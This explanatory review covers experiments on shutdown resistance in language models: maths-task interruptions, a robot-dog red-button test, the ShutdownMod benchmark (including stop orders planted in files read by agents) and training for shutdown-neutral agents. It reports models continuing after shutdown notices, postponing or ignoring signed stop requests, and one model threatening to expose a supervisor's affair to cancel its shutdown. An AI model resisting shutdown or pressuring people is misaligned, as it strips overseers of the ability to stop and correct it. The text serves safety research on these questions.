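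An operator can still force a model to stop by ending the program that runs it. To test whether the model would cooperate, experimenters leave it a way to continue and count how often it does.

### Interrupting a maths test

Thorstad calls the study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. According to his account, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a text warning that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

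When the models had no instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable ones, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and an instruction to prioritize shutdown over literally everything else reduced it to 2%.

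Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version of the experiment in 2025, after an early report of these results. It tested three models and used a stricter count, treating anything but an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. The shutdown notice hadn't said that complying meant asking for another problem. When the team told the models this explicitly, the resistance disappeared, as Thorstad reports. It didn't return when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them, which should have provoked any model that valued its own survival, unless the model thought the threat was part of a test. The models also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers. Resistance in this experiment therefore seems to come mainly from the conflict between the instructions to finish and to stop.

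Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is good evidence that future systems will resist while causing a catastrophe. The maths task was the only task in a single study, and it involved no significant harm. Once the models were told to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Clearer instructions can also remove the resistance.

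The maths task shows that a very ordinary goal can be enough to produce resistance, just as a factory agent could have reason to cut its stop line for the sake of 10 parts. It can't show what a model would do if continuing were disastrous. The success of clearer instructions is less reassuring for designing a shutdown signal than for estimating the risk of catastrophe. An instruction in the prompt is the nearest thing a language model has to a written definition of the press event, yet the same instruction worked almost perfectly on GPT-5 and left Grok 4 resisting in most trials. The DeepMind team found wording that worked on all three of its models, but it could first study how they failed in that particular setting, which an overseer sending a stop signal in an emergency can't do.

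### A red button and a robot dog

Palisade Research, which ran the maths experiment, also tested a physical signal in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model controlled a robot dog and was assigned to patrol a room. It could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the robot down on its next action. A trial counted as resistance if the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown.

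The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the results don't establish that the model resisted less often with a real robot. When Palisade Research explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, this reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

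The model could act in the time between the person pressing the button and the shutdown itself. A button that cut the motors' power directly would have removed that delay, but the stop would have been less controlled. The model also learned about the press by watching a person's hand, which a factory agent with cameras could do too, even if its designers had defined the press as a voltage.

### Inserting a stop request into recorded work

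*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a much wider range of tasks. Each test cut off the record of an AI agent working on a programming task, inserted a shutdown request and asked the model under test to respond. The study used 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to repair in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs for an agent typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers). With six versions of the request and ten insertion points, there were 63,000 planned tests.

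The signal was a text message with a digital signature. The model's instructions identified a trusted operator by key and listed four possible responses: stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a separate program to check the signature. The instructions explained how to respond but didn't require the model to obey, though every message contained a command to stop. Postponing, refusing or proposing more work on the task counted as non-compliance. The experimenters blocked the proposed work, so there was no active process for the model to keep running.

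By this measure, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of responses on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three collections.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, with the same requests sent as plain text. These requests had no signature, trusted operator or way to check them. Non-compliance rose sharply for several models. On Terminal-Bench 2, it went from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. But these rates are not directly comparable, because a reply that registered no decision, such as a blank one, counted as non-compliance only in the plain-text runs. The share of responses in which the model chose to stop is a fairer comparison.

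In a further test, the experimenters hid a stop order in files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore such an order, since anybody who can edit a file could have put it there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Stopped for a signed request | Stopped for a plain-text request | Stopped for an order planted in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
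| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often for signed requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped less often, perhaps because the extra procedure confused it. A fifth of its replies to signed requests registered no decision. The signature alone may not explain the other models' improvement, since the signed runs also named an operator and reminded the model with each request that it could check.

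Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to check a request's source can avoid missing genuine shutdown requests only by obeying more planted ones, and vice versa. Gemini rarely misses a genuine plain-text request but stops for most planted ones, and Qwen does the reverse. However, the plain-text column averages over six messages, while the planted orders all used the same one of these, which said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. When that message arrived as a plain-text request, Fable 5 complied 96% of the time, and it obeyed only one of the 32 planted copies. Kimi and DeepSeek always complied with the plain-text request and obeyed five planted copies each. With this wording, some models can tell fairly well from an order's position whether it is meant for them. Steinberg and Gal's robots had a harder problem, because their false warnings arrived in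 the same transcript that a real warning would have used.

### Whether the models used the signature

The models varied widely in how often they checked signatures. On Terminal-Bench 2, Grok 4.6 confirmed the signature in 84% of its responses and GPT-5.6-Sol in only 7%, though both stopped almost every time. GPT-5.6-Sol might therefore stop just as readily for a forged request. Biyani and colleagues never sent a message with a false signature, so their results don't show whether it would, or whether a model would keep working after a check had failed.

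Models didn't always stop after a successful check either. Kimi once confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the checking program had confirmed the signature. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the cases where it had received confirmation and 28.7% of the others. The checks may have helped, but Qwen chose when to make them and may have checked mostly when it was already likely to stop.

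If a separate program can verify the signature, it can also end the agent's process without the model's cooperation. That cooperation then matters mainly for what a forced stop can't do, such as setting down a crane's load before shutdown.

### Why the models carried on

A signal-based definition leaves out the reason for a shutdown, but these models responded differently depending on the reason in the message. The emergency halt and a warning about the computing budget both included an order to terminate immediately. In the plain-text runs on Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 failed to comply with the emergency halt 4% of the time and with the budget warning 70% of the time. Kimi treated one budget warning as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

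Biyani and colleagues used another AI system to sort the explanations that models gave in the signed runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few came after the model had run the check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. Another 22% gave priority to the task. On SWE-bench Verified, about half gave no reason and carried on working, so an operator who looked only for open refusals would have missed them. Such explanations don't necessarily reveal what caused the behaviour.

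Some of the non-compliance looks like a clerical mistake. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a usable label on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order to stop but chose "postpone" instead of "stop". In a deployed system, such a mistake could still leave the agent running.

The timing of the request also mattered, but its effect varied by model. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% near the start of the recorded work to 6.1% near the end, when the task is more likely to appear nearly finished. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because its responses described fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

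An operator also can't safely assume that one company's models all behave alike. In a smaller test of nineteen models, Biyani and colleagues sent a plain request to stop during each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied every time, but its Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of cases. Fifteen of the nineteen failed to comply in 10% of cases or fewer.

### What a test of compliance leaves out

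A model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a set of transcripts from real use. Four of the seven tested models had no recorded non-compliance on SWE-chat, so their good results didn't depend on the more obvious tests. But the judges' estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised the tests.

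Every *ShutdownMod* test begins after somebody has sent the shutdown signal. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model could therefore get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never sending one.

In an earlier experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 did have a chance to prevent a shutdown. It had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model had not yet received a shutdown signal, so even a model that always obeyed such signals could have made this threat.

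### Training agents not to mind when they stop

An instruction in a prompt has to work afresh each time, so some researchers try to train agents to allow shutdown. The training algorithm can affect whether an agent accepts interruption. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 experiment in which Leike and colleagues tested Orseau and Armstrong's theory of interruption in a small simulated world. An agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed itself to be interrupted, as the theory predicts, but one trained with A2C learned to resist. A2C adjusts an agent's choices directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and the protection that Orseau and Armstrong found in Q-learning doesn't extend to methods of this kind.

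Thornley and colleagues designed a reward for use with such methods, meant to produce the agent Thornley proposed, which has no preference about when it stops. Their simulated agents collect coins on a small grid. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps, but the agent can press a button that delays the end. If an agent could reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time and a coin worth 4 only by pressing the button, and was rewarded for the value of its coins, it would learn to press the button every time.

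Under the new reward, the agent plays a series of runs in identical-looking grids and can't remember the earlier ones. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so taking the 2 in a short run and taking the 4 in a long run both give c/m = 1. *N* is the number of earlier runs of that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

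In the first run, the multiplier in front of c/m is 1. If that run was short, the multiplier in the second run is 0.9^0.5 (about 0.95) for another short run and 0.9^−0.5 (about 1.05) for a long one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best it can do is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in the time it has. In their experiments, simple agents learned to do roughly this, and did not need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

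Each of those agents learned only a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices, each with five options.

Each agent received two scores. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins it collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality* measures how evenly it chooses between the lengths. It is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

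| Agent and training method | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, RLOO | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 21% of the time and the other 79%, while 0.96 means about 38% and 62%. On the new grids, the networks scored 11% higher on usefulness with PPO and 18% higher with A2C than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that having to vary their choices kept the networks from learning the training grids too narrowly.

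Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. The usefulness score can't rule this out, because it compares the agent only with others that stop at the same time. With coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4 per run, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3, and both score 1.0. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total value of coins collected would be closer to what "usefulness" ordinarily means. They use Thornley's theory to argue that a neutral agent would still be useful in the real world, where it can rarely choose exactly when it will stop.

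The grids also contain no shutdown signal. A run ends when its time is up, and pressing the delay button half the time counts as success. These experiments therefore test whether training can produce a lack of preference, while the claim that such an agent won't resist a real signal rests on the theory.

A later version of the language-model experiment came closer to testing this by letting models pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training roughly halved the average probability of paying, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice in more than half of the test prompts before training and in almost none afterwards. But a fully neutral agent would never pay, and these two still did so about a quarter of the time.
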